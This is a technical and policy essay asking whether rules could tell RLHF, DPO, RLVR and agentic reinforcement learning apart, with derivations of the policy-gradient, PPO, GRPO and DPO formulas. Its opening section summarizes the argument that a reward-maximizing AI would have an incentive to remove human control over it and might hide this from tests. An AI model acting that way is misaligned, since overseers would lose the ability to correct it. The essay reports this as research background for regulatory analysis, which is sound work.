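# Can a Rule Tell Preference Optimization, Reasoning Reinforcement Learning and Agentic Reinforcement Learning Apart?

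## What the training labels mean and why a rule would separate them

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, then train it further to answer questions, solve problems or carry out tasks. The later stages have names such as RLHF, DPO, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and agentic reinforcement learning. A declaration rule would require a developer to state which kinds of training it has run, and a regulator drafting one would probably want to ask whether the developer trained the model to act as an agent. Here, an agent takes an action toward a goal, observes the result and acts again, as a coding system does when it edits a program, runs the tests and edits again. Most developers could quickly list the methods they had used, but it is harder to say whether those methods amount to training an agent, because researchers coined the names one at a time and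 had no legal boundary in mind.

### Why anyone would ask

The question comes out of proposals to permit powerful AI that works as a tool while restricting AI that acts on its own. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They argue that if an advanced system aims to maximize its reward and people can withhold that reward, the system has an incentive to remove those people's control over it. They also think testing is unlikely to uncover this tendency in a system capable enough to be dangerous. If that is right, a regulator has to look at how the developer made the system, so they propose mandatory reporting alongside controls on production.

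Two proposals describe what would still be allowed. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, want developers to build a "Scientist AI", which estimates how probable statements are and takes no other action. They divide agency into affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence, and hold that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes a similar division into autonomy, generality and intelligence. Under his proposal, a developer could train a model strong in one of these without telling anyone, but would have to register with a national authority for a model strong in two, and have the authority approve a safety plan before training a model strong in all three. Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong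 in generality only. A successor that matched human experts would be strong in two. Agentic training is an obvious way to make that successor able to carry out long tasks without much supervision, which would raise the developer's duty from registration to prior approval.

These authors draw the line in different places. Aguirre's test is what a system can do, or "can easily be made to" do, so training is only evidence of autonomy. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put the line inside training itself. Their predictor must learn from a fixed dataset, and no update may depend on what happens after someone uses its outputs. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, illustrates the reason with a footballer who forecasts his own team's defeat and then makes the forecast accurate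 by throwing the match. This requirement excludes much more than agentic training. The 2026 paper counts RLHF among the causes of "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified, because RLHF rewards outputs for their effect on the people judging them. A rule built on that view would cover ordinary chatbots, so a rule meant to single out models trained on long tasks needs a narrower line.

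Asking about training at all is also open to objection, because developers can turn a model into an agent afterward with scaffolding, software that gives the model a goal, carries out the actions it proposes and feeds back the results. Bengio and colleagues concede in their 2025 paper that this works with a language model straight from pre-training, and even with a Scientist AI. Aguirre likewise doubts that anyone can easily build a very general and capable system that resists being turned into an agent. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) states the rival approach in its title. When CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, reported on a workshop about agents in 2024, it found no consensus definition and instead used four characteristics, all concerning what a system does: more complex goals, more complex environments, independent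 planning and adaptation, and direct action.

So a developer's "no" would not show that the model can't be used as an agent. A regulator would learn more from a "yes", because it would mean that the developer had deliberately rewarded success at acting. That is hard to establish by examining the finished model, but the developer can easily check its own records.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer trains the model to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large amount of text. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says the text often runs to 5 to 50 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which does little except continue text. In Lambert's example, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B completes "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George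 W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

Everything after that is post-training, which *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes as a collection of techniques for refining a model's behavior and giving it new skills. The paper gives the recipe for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the largest of which started from the same Llama base. Given the same words, that model names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

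Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to reproduce example responses. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts.

Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own attempts. The *policy* is the language model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next output. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, which the policy generates during training. The *reward* is a numerical score for the rollout, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make outputs like the high-reward ones more probable. Training is *on-policy* when the current model generates the rollouts, rather than an older version or another source.

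For agents, the *environment* is whatever receives the model's actions during training and returns results, such as a code sandbox, a search engine or a simulated user. A *turn* is one output from the model followed by a response from the environment or a user. In a lot of reinforcement learning on language models, the model receives a prompt and writes only one response, and the rollout ends with a score.

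### The labels and their origins

**RLHF**, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from people's preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. The policy then learns to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Lambert's lecture traces the idea to a 2008 system in which humans scored an agent's actions, and then to Paul Christiano and colleagues, who in 2017 trained agents on Atari games from people's preferences between stretches of play. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) also lists a web-browsing system from 2021 among the early uses. In 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT established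 the sequence that others copied for several years: SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO). RLHF thus began with systems that took many actions in a row and was later applied to single responses.

**DPO** (direct preference optimization), introduced in 2023, uses the same kind of comparison without a separate reward model. The developer trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, using a loss function (the quantity minimized during training) that favors the preferred response over the rejected one. In the basic form, the pairs already exist, so the model doesn't have to generate anything during training. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance for far less money and trouble. It dominated open models in 2024. *Preference optimization* is the broader term for training on judgments that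 one response is better than another, with or without reinforcement learning.

**RLVR**, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program that checks the output. The program compares the final answer to a math problem with the known one, or runs tests on a piece of code, and rewards the model only if the result passes. Lambert and colleagues coined the name in Tülu 3 in late 2024 for the last stage of their training recipe, which followed SFT and DPO. In their largest model, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, from 30.4 to 49.8 but lowered the score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, from 63.4 to 59.9. RLVR then raised the MATH score to 67.3 and barely changed the chat score. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the method famous in 2025 with its R1 model. The RLHF Book, Lambert's online textbook, estimates that post-training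 took only about 5% of the computing behind R1, and the share has since grown at other developers.

R1 also spread the use of **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm from 2024. PPO needs an extra network to estimate how well the model should do on a prompt. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026), which describes training software from the company Xiaohongshu, explains that GRPO saves memory by dropping that network and comparing several rollouts for the same prompt instead. GRPO works with any numerical reward, whether from a reward model or a test suite.

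**Reasoning RL** is reinforcement learning meant to improve step-by-step problem solving. The term has no single origin, but it dates from the period of OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI showed that o1's scores rose steadily as it multiplied the compute used for reinforcement learning, and also rose as the model used more compute on each answer. Developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), because a program can check answers in mathematics and code. The model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and in the simplest version it receives no outside input while writing.

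**Agentic RL** is reinforcement learning in which the model acts over several turns and sees the results of its actions before acting again. Relax distinguishes it by the model's interaction with external environments across many steps before any reward arrives. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) define the model as a policy that makes a sequence of decisions in a changing environment it observes only in part. The label spread in 2025, and their survey already draws on more than 500 works. Lambert's rough chronology of post-training lists simple SFT in 2023, DPO in 2024, RLVR in 2025 and agentic, multi-turn training in 2026. This fairly describes where attention went, but the web-browsing system of 2021 shows that the practice is older than the name.

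### Different parts of one recipe

Specialists run into trouble when they use these labels as a single list, although in that order the labels look like successive generations of one technique, from which a developer would pick the latest. The Relax paper lists RLVR among algorithms, after PPO and GRPO, but a page later defines it by the source of its reward. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues contrast agentic RL with "preference-based" training, but they count as preference-based the rule-based checking that DeepSeek used for R1, which involves nobody's preferences. Lambert, in a table comparing methods, says that RLHF has no environment, which is true when it is used to train chatbots but was not true when it was used on Atari games.

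The trouble goes away once each label is read as a description of one part of the recipe.

| Label | What it describes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Source of reward: a model of human preferences | Single response or many turns; which algorithm |
| RLVR | Source of reward: a program or fixed rule | Single response or many turns; which algorithm |
| DPO | Loss function | Who judged the pairs; what the responses contain |
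| PPO, GRPO | Algorithm for updating the model | Source of reward; single response or many turns |
| Reasoning RL | Purpose | Source of reward; whether the model uses tools |
| Agentic RL | Setting: the model acts and sees results | Source of reward; which algorithm |

One run can therefore carry several accurate labels. Suppose a developer puts a model into a sandbox with a faulty program. The model reads files, changes them and runs commands for forty turns. Hidden tests then check whether the repair works, and GRPO updates the model based on the results. This is RLVR because a program supplies the reward, and it is agentic RL because the model acts and sees what happened. If the developer's aim was better problem solving, it is also reasoning RL. If a reward model trained on programmers' opinions of finished repairs replaced the tests, the same forty turns would be RLHF. The description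 "GRPO with verifiable rewards" is correct for the original run, but it also fits a run in which the model only answers one arithmetic question.

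## The update rule that all reinforcement learning stages share

GRPO's formula uses only the rewards and the probabilities that the model gave to its own outputs, so it can train a model on repair tasks that take forty turns or on single arithmetic questions. It has no term for the sandbox, search engine or user that supplied the rest of the text. PPO and the older methods behind it share this property, which follows from the aim of maximizing the average reward.

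### From average reward to an update

Let $\theta$ stand for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Let $\tau$ stand for a rollout, $R(\tau)$ for its reward, and $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces it. The model chooses its words partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many different rollouts. The developer wants the weights that give the highest reward on average:

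$$J(\theta)=\sum_{\tau}p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)$$

This is the expected reward, the average over all possible rollouts, each counted in proportion to its probability. To raise it, the developer needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which a small change to the weights increases $J$ fastest.

Nobody can add up every possible rollout, because even a hundred-word reply has far too many versions. The Stanford course notes *Policy Gradients* get around this with an identity from calculus, $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$. Substituting it gives

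$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts that the model itself generates. A sample is enough to estimate an average, so the developer can generate some rollouts, score them and work from those. For each rollout, $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)$ is the change to the weights that would make it more probable, and $R(\tau)$ sets how strongly to apply that change. This basic policy gradient method, called REINFORCE, dates from 1992.

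### Why the environment drops out

The probability of a whole rollout is a product of the model's choices and the environment's responses. Write $s_0$ for the starting point, usually a prompt, $a_t$ for the model's action at step $t$, and $s_{t+1}$ for the situation that follows. Then

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\rho_0(s_0)$ is the probability of that starting point, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ is the probability that the environment responds as it did. The symbol $\prod$ multiplies the factors for all the steps up to the last one, $T$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

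$$\log p_\theta(\tau)=\log\rho_0(s_0)+\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\sum_{t=0}^{T}\log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The weights appear only in the middle term. An update can change how often the model runs a test suite, but it can't change what the test suite returns for a given program. The other two terms therefore have a gradient of zero. OpenAI's *第三部分:策略优化介绍*, a chapter on policy optimization from its Spinning Up course, crosses them out one by one. What remains is

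$$\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

For example, suppose a model searches the web with probability 0.2, the search engine returns a useful page with probability 0.7, and the model then answers correctly with probability 0.5. The sequence has probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.07. If an update raises the probability of searching to 0.22, the probability of the sequence rises by 10%, to 0.077. If the search engine returned a useful page with probability only 0.1, the same update would raise the probability of the sequence from 0.010 to 0.011, also by 10%. The gradient of a logarithm measures proportional change, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the search engine.

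The environment still affects what the model learns, because it helps determine which rollouts occur and which of them succeed. With the bad search engine, this successful sequence would turn up one-seventh as often, and training would reinforce searching less. But the developer never has to know $P$ or calculate its gradient, so the environment can be a Linux sandbox, a commercial search engine or a person. The derivation assumes that the environment stays the same when the weights change. Strictly speaking, that assumption would fail if the simulated user were a copy of the model that received the same updates, and a trainer that used the formula anyway would be treating the copy as fixed.

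For a language model, each token can be treated as an action and all the text before it as the situation. A 300-token chat reply then contributes 300 terms to the sum, and an 8,000-token proof contributes 8,000. In a fifty-turn coding session, the sum includes every token the model wrote but not the file contents and error messages between turns.

The formulas in the survey by Zhang and colleagues fit this picture, although the survey presents agentic RL as a paradigm shift. For preference-based training, it gives the objective as the expected value of a single reward, $r(a)$. For agents, the objective is the expected value of $\sum_t\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If the rollout has only one step, the sum has only one term and $\gamma^0$ equals 1, so the second objective becomes the first. The tasks do differ a great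 deal, as the survey says, but it introduces one set of algorithms for both.

### PPO's clipped ratio and GRPO's group

REINFORCE is noisy in its simplest form. If rewards run from 0 to 1, every rollout that earns a reward above 0 pushes the weights toward repeating it, even a mediocre one. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for that prompt, from each rollout's reward. The difference is the advantage $A$. Rollouts that did better than expected become more probable, and those that did worse become less probable. The baseline doesn't change the gradient on average, because probabilities add up to 1, which makes the terms it multiplies cancel out over the model's own rollouts. It does make a gradient estimate from a small sample more reliable.

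PPO deals with a different problem. Rollouts are expensive, so developers usually make several updates from one batch, and after the first update the model is no longer the one that generated the batch. PPO keeps track of the difference with a ratio for each token:

$$w_t=\frac{p_t^{\text{new}}}{p_t^{\text{old}}}$$

Here $p_t^{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the current model gives to token $a_t$, and $p_t^{\text{old}}$ is the probability that the older model gave to it when generating the rollout. For an output $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, PPO then maximizes

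$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\min\big(w_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. The clip function leaves the ratio alone between 0.8 and 1.2 and replaces anything outside that range with the nearer limit.

Suppose updates have raised a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.13, so the ratio is 1.3. If the advantage is +1, the two quantities in the brackets are 1.3 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, a constant, so raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective, and the gradient for that token is zero. If the advantage is −1, the quantities are −1.3 and −1.2. The minimum is −1.3, which still depends on the weights, so training continues to lower the probability. Clipping therefore blocks an update only when the advantage favors moving the probability further from its value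 under the old policy.

The extra network that usually supplies PPO's advantages, called the critic, is often as large as the policy. GRPO keeps the clipped ratio but does without the critic. The model generates $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, with rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$, and rollout $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{d_R}$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $d_R$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they are spread. Every token that the model wrote in rollout $i$ gets the same $A_i$. The original version also included a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which many later versions drop or modify.

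### A worked example

Take four rollouts for one prompt, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. The first rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (The sample version of the standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, would give +1.5 and −0.5.)

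Some variants only subtract the mean, which leaves +0.75 and −0.25. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, list three of them, Dr. GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++, whose developers hold that dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias related to difficulty. The division gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always passes. It multiplies the advantages by 2 when two rollouts out of four succeed, by 2.3 when one in four succeeds, and by 3 when one in eight succeeds.

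If all the rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The algorithms DAPO and CISPO then sample again until a rollout succeeds, which can triple the average amount of computation (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026, *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*).

Now suppose the prompt asked for a polite reply to a wedding invitation, and the rewards came from a reward model trained on people's preferences, as in RLHF. The best reply gets an advantage of +1.73. Real reward models give less tidy scores, but scores of 3.1, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.1 lead to the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the scores. So do scores of 9, 5, 5 and 5, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

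Suppose instead that the prompt was an equation and that a program checked the answers and found only the first rollout correct. This is RLVR, and the advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. Or suppose each rollout was a forty-turn session in a sandbox, and only the repair from the first session passed the hidden tests. The +1.73 then applies to every token the model wrote during the successful session, and the −0.58 to every token it wrote during the failed ones. Nobody could tell from the advantages alone which of these runs had produced them.

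### What changes in the code

Two parts of the training software have to change when a developer moves from single responses to agents. The first is the function that produces rollouts. For a single response, it sends the prompt to the model and collects text until the model stops. For an agent, it runs a loop in which the model writes text and the software carries out any tool call it finds, appends the result and has the model continue.

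The other part is the loss mask, a list of ones and zeros that tells the trainer which tokens to learn from. At the end of an agentic rollout, the trainer has one long sequence, and the model wrote only some of it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, write out the objective that existing PPO and GRPO methods typically apply to such a sequence. Let $L_{i,t}$ stand for the clipped minimum from PPO's formula at token $t$ of rollout $i$, with $A_i$ as the advantage. The trainer then maximizes the average, over many prompts, of

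$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}\,L_{i,t}}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}$$

The mask value $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if the model wrote token $t$ of rollout $i$ and 0 if the environment supplied it. Each fraction is therefore the average of $L_{i,t}$ over the tokens the model wrote. The mask implements the step in the derivation where the environment's terms dropped out. Without it, a successful session would also train the model to produce the error messages and search results it had read. Single-response training leaves the prompt out of the loss for the same reason, so masking alone does not show that a run is agentic. In agentic training, masked tokens also appear between the model's outputs.

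The documentation of open training libraries shows that a developer has to change little to make training agentic. According to verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support*, the developer turns on a setting called `multi_turn` and lists the available tools. A tool can be an ordinary Python function, and the examples are a weather report and a calculator. According to verl's *Agent Loop*, the developer's rollout function must return the prompt tokens, the response tokens and a mask that marks tokens from the model with 1 and tokens from a tool with 0. A dataset can also send particular samples to the multi-turn loop, so a single run may be agentic for some prompts and not for others.

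TRL, a Hugging Face library, uses the same `GRPOTrainer` to train agents. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments* distinguishes between tools that keep no memory between calls and environments with a state that the model's actions change, as when it navigates a website. One example trains a small model to play Wordle, with four games per prompt and a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. If the model wins one of the four games, the rewards match those in the worked example. Another example trains one model on both Wordle and Catch, a game where it moves a paddle under a falling ball, and uses a dataset column to record which game each prompt belongs to.

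NVIDIA's *Training Approaches*, part of the documentation for its NeMo Gym software, describes a GRPO rollout as running from the initial prompt through tool use to a final score. It says that verifiable rewards move the "center of gravity" from the optimizer to the environment. The slides *From Responses To Trajectories*, from PyTorch Conference Europe 2026, similarly say that agentic training keeps GRPO's objective and that the hard part of the engineering is managing environments, tools and masks.

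Small errors in this part can badly damage training. Software often reads the model's output as text to find a tool call, then converts the whole conversation back into tokens for the next turn. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* explains that this conversion sometimes yields different tokens from the ones the model chose. The trainer then computes its update for a sequence the model never produced, and it may not report an error. verl now replays a few fixed conversations before training begins and by default stops the run if the boundaries between turns don't match.

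A developer can also run the multi-turn loop in software outside the trainer. Hugging Face's *Coding Agent Training with TRL (Pi)* applies a GRPO trainer to a complete coding agent that has its own planner, tools and stopping rule. The agent runs as usual, and a separate layer records what it does. A regulator who looked only for a multi-turn loop inside the trainer could miss this case.

Names in the code are unreliable too. The documentation for a smaller library, PSRL's *Agentic RL*, lists interchangeable rollout functions, and the one for single-turn RLVR is registered as `generate_only_agent`. A keyword search for "agent" would therefore flag a run in which the model only answered questions. Tool and environment settings, together with some stored rollouts, would be much better evidence than the algorithm's name or names in the code.

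### A formula that also covers supervised training

The common form extends beyond reinforcement learning. Lv and colleagues show that the gradients of many post-training methods fit one expression, which they call the unified policy gradient estimator:

$$\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\;\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\;\hat A\;\nabla\pi_\theta$$

The last factor, $\nabla\pi_\theta$, is the change to the model's weights that makes an output more probable, and it is the same for every method. The estimated advantage $\hat A$ sets the direction and strength of the update. The probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ adjusts how much rare outputs count, and $\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}$ turns some updates off, as PPO's clipping does. REINFORCE fits this rule because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ equals $\nabla\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$, so its $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the current model's probability.

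The expression comes from a single objective that rewards success and penalizes distance from a set of demonstrations. SFT then looks like reinforcement learning in which every example has an advantage of 1, though the paper notes that this slightly stretches the notion of a policy gradient.

Their framework omitted DPO, and Yan and colleagues added it in 2026. In their version, the preferred response has a positive advantage and the rejected response a negative one of the same size:

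$$\hat A=\pm\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(r^--r^+)\big)$$

Here $r^+$ is the change in the logarithm of the preferred response's probability since training began, and $r^-$ is the same quantity for the rejected response. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant the developer chooses. At the start, $r^+$ and $r^-$ are both zero, so the advantages are $+\beta/2$ and $-\beta/2$. The advantages shrink toward zero as the model comes to favor the preferred response. Other researchers have related the methods more directly by showing that GRPO with two rollouts per prompt is equivalent to an online form of DPO.

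| Method | Advantage | Value of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 for every example | Probability under the current model | Demonstrations |
| REINFORCE | +1 or −1 | Probability under the current model | The model's own rollouts |
| PPO | Reward compared with a critic's estimate | Probability under the model that generated the rollout | The model's own rollouts |
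| GRPO | Reward compared with the group | Probability under the model that generated the rollout | The model's own rollouts |
| DPO | Positive for preferred, negative for rejected | Probability under the current model | Usually existing pairs |

Lv and colleagues also used the framework to build an algorithm that mixes SFT and reinforcement learning. In their experiments with Qwen models, the algorithm generates eight attempts at each math question. If every attempt fails, it trains the model on a written solution. Otherwise, it applies reinforcement learning to the attempts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 52.7 on six math benchmarks, compared with 46.5 for SFT followed by GRPO. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, however, it scored 21.9, slightly below the 22.8 from SFT alone.

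When Yan and colleagues repeated the method, the share of SFT examples fell to about 2% by the end of training. A developer who used this method could not accurately label one stage SFT and the next reinforcement learning, because the algorithm chooses between them for each question.

$\hat A$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ can be chosen so freely that a great many training methods could fit the expression, so the fact that two methods fit it is weak evidence that they are alike in practice. The expression also doesn't specify where the text comes from, which is why the table needs a separate column for it. SFT on a demonstration and REINFORCE on a successful rollout apply the same update to a given piece of text, but a person or another model wrote the demonstration, while the model being trained wrote the rollout.

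The gradients of GRPO and DPO also differ in size. GRPO works token by token, while DPO works on whole responses. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the DPO gradient typically had a magnitude between 10 and 100, while GRPO's stayed below 0.1, so adding the two without rescaling them would mostly amount to doing DPO.

The update rule leaves out the environment, which is its most important omission for a declaration rule. Both groups tested their methods on mathematics, and Yan and colleagues assume a single turn unless they say otherwise. The formula would be the same for an agent because the environment's terms cancel. A definition based on the update rule would therefore either include everything from SFT to agentic RL or separate the stages by a technical detail, such as clipping, that is unrelated to acting in the world.

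### Credit for individual turns

Some algorithms do treat agents differently. Ordinary GRPO gives one advantage to a whole rollout, which is crude when the rollout is long. If a model deletes a file it needs in the third turn, restores it in the ninth and eventually passes the tests, both actions get the same advantage of +1.73. Methods for turn-level credit assignment try to give each turn its own advantage, and Zhang and colleagues name GiGPO as an early example.

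Li and colleagues split a rollout's advantage at each turn into three parts: how promising the situation already was, how much the turn helped, and how lucky the rest of the rollout was. Only the second part should affect the update for that turn, but the other two can be large enough to give a good action a negative advantage.

Their method, RTPO, returns to the start of a turn, generates several alternatives and follows each to the end. Because the alternatives share a starting situation, differences between their results can't come from earlier turns. RTPO starts with the last turn and works backward, so it has already improved the model's play in later turns when it evaluates an early action. They report improvements of 21.5% over methods that give one advantage per rollout and 10.8% over other turn-level methods.

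Dividing a rollout at its turns works only for rollouts that have them, but the idea of assigning credit to parts of a rollout is not specific to agents. PPO's critic can estimate a different advantage at each token of a single response. Lv and colleagues mention several attempts to assign token-level advantages, with varying success, and Zhang and colleagues list Step-DPO, which supervises individual steps. One practical difference is that a trainer can restart a proof from any sentence by keeping the text up to that point, but to restart a coding session, it must also restore the files and running programs.

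The other sources of instability that Li and colleagues identify are similarly mixed, and one of them arises mainly in multi-turn work. During a long session, the software may shorten or summarize the history given to the model, but the trainer later recalculates the probabilities using the full history. The ratio $w_t$ then compares probabilities for the same token after two different texts. verl documents a related mismatch with some Qwen models, whose standard conversation format deletes the reasoning from earlier turns.

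Another problem is that short rollouts may finish and update the model while older weights are still generating the long ones. Long proofs can cause this as easily as long coding sessions. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a further mismatch in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Developers commonly use one program to generate rollouts and another to compute updates, and tiny rounding differences led the two programs to choose different subnetworks about 10% of the time. In one of the paper's experiments, GRPO training on mathematics problems collapsed at step 120. Recording the choices made during generation and reusing them during training improved stability in both mathematics and software engineering.

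A turn-level method in a training recipe is thus good evidence that the developer trained the model over several turns. The lack of one is only weak evidence of single-turn training, because ordinary GRPO can also train agents using a single advantage for the entire session.

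## How preference optimization, reinforcement learning and filtered fine-tuning overlap

A developer can train a model on its successes and failures without running anything labeled reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse responses. In filtered fine-tuning, the developer discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the successes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes DPO as free of reinforcement learning. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on research agents, calls it an "offline RL method", one that learns from data collected beforehand. Both descriptions are fair, because DPO derives its loss from the RLHF objective, but that loss resembles ordinary classification.

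### From a penalized reward to the DPO loss

RLHF rewards good responses and penalizes the model for drifting from where it started. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response, $r(x,y)$ for its reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, usually the model after SFT. (This is a different use of the symbol from the one in the unified estimator.) The developer wants the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

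$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

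Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The bottom of this fraction doesn't add up to 1 over all responses, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one:

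$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$, which doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible replies. The reference model gives reply A a probability of 0.2 and reply B 0.8, the rewards are 2 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Multiplying A's 0.2 by $e^2$, or 7.39, gives 1.48, while B stays at 0.8. Dividing both by their sum, 2.28, gives 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the penalty for drifting from the reference model would be smaller, and A would rise to 0.93.

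With a real language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\left[\log Z(x)+\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The derivation then uses the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction. In the example, the logarithms of the two ratios are 1.18 and −0.82, which differ by 2, the same as the difference in reward.

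The last step replaces $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and looks for the weights that make people's recorded choices most probable:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)\big],\qquad \Delta=\beta\,\big[h(y^+)-h(y^-)\big]$$

Here $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The margin $\Delta$ measures how much more the model has come to favor the preferred response since training began. For each pair, a training step moves the weights in the direction

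$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-|x)\big]$$

The factor in front of the DPO gradient is the shrinking advantage that Yan and colleagues assigned to the method. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate without it.

DPO matches RLHF exactly only at the optimum, and only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data contain enough comparisons and the network can represent the optimal policy $\pi^*$. Before training reaches the optimum, a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. The original DPO experiments covered movie-review sentiment, summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

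### The gradient that GRPO and DPO share

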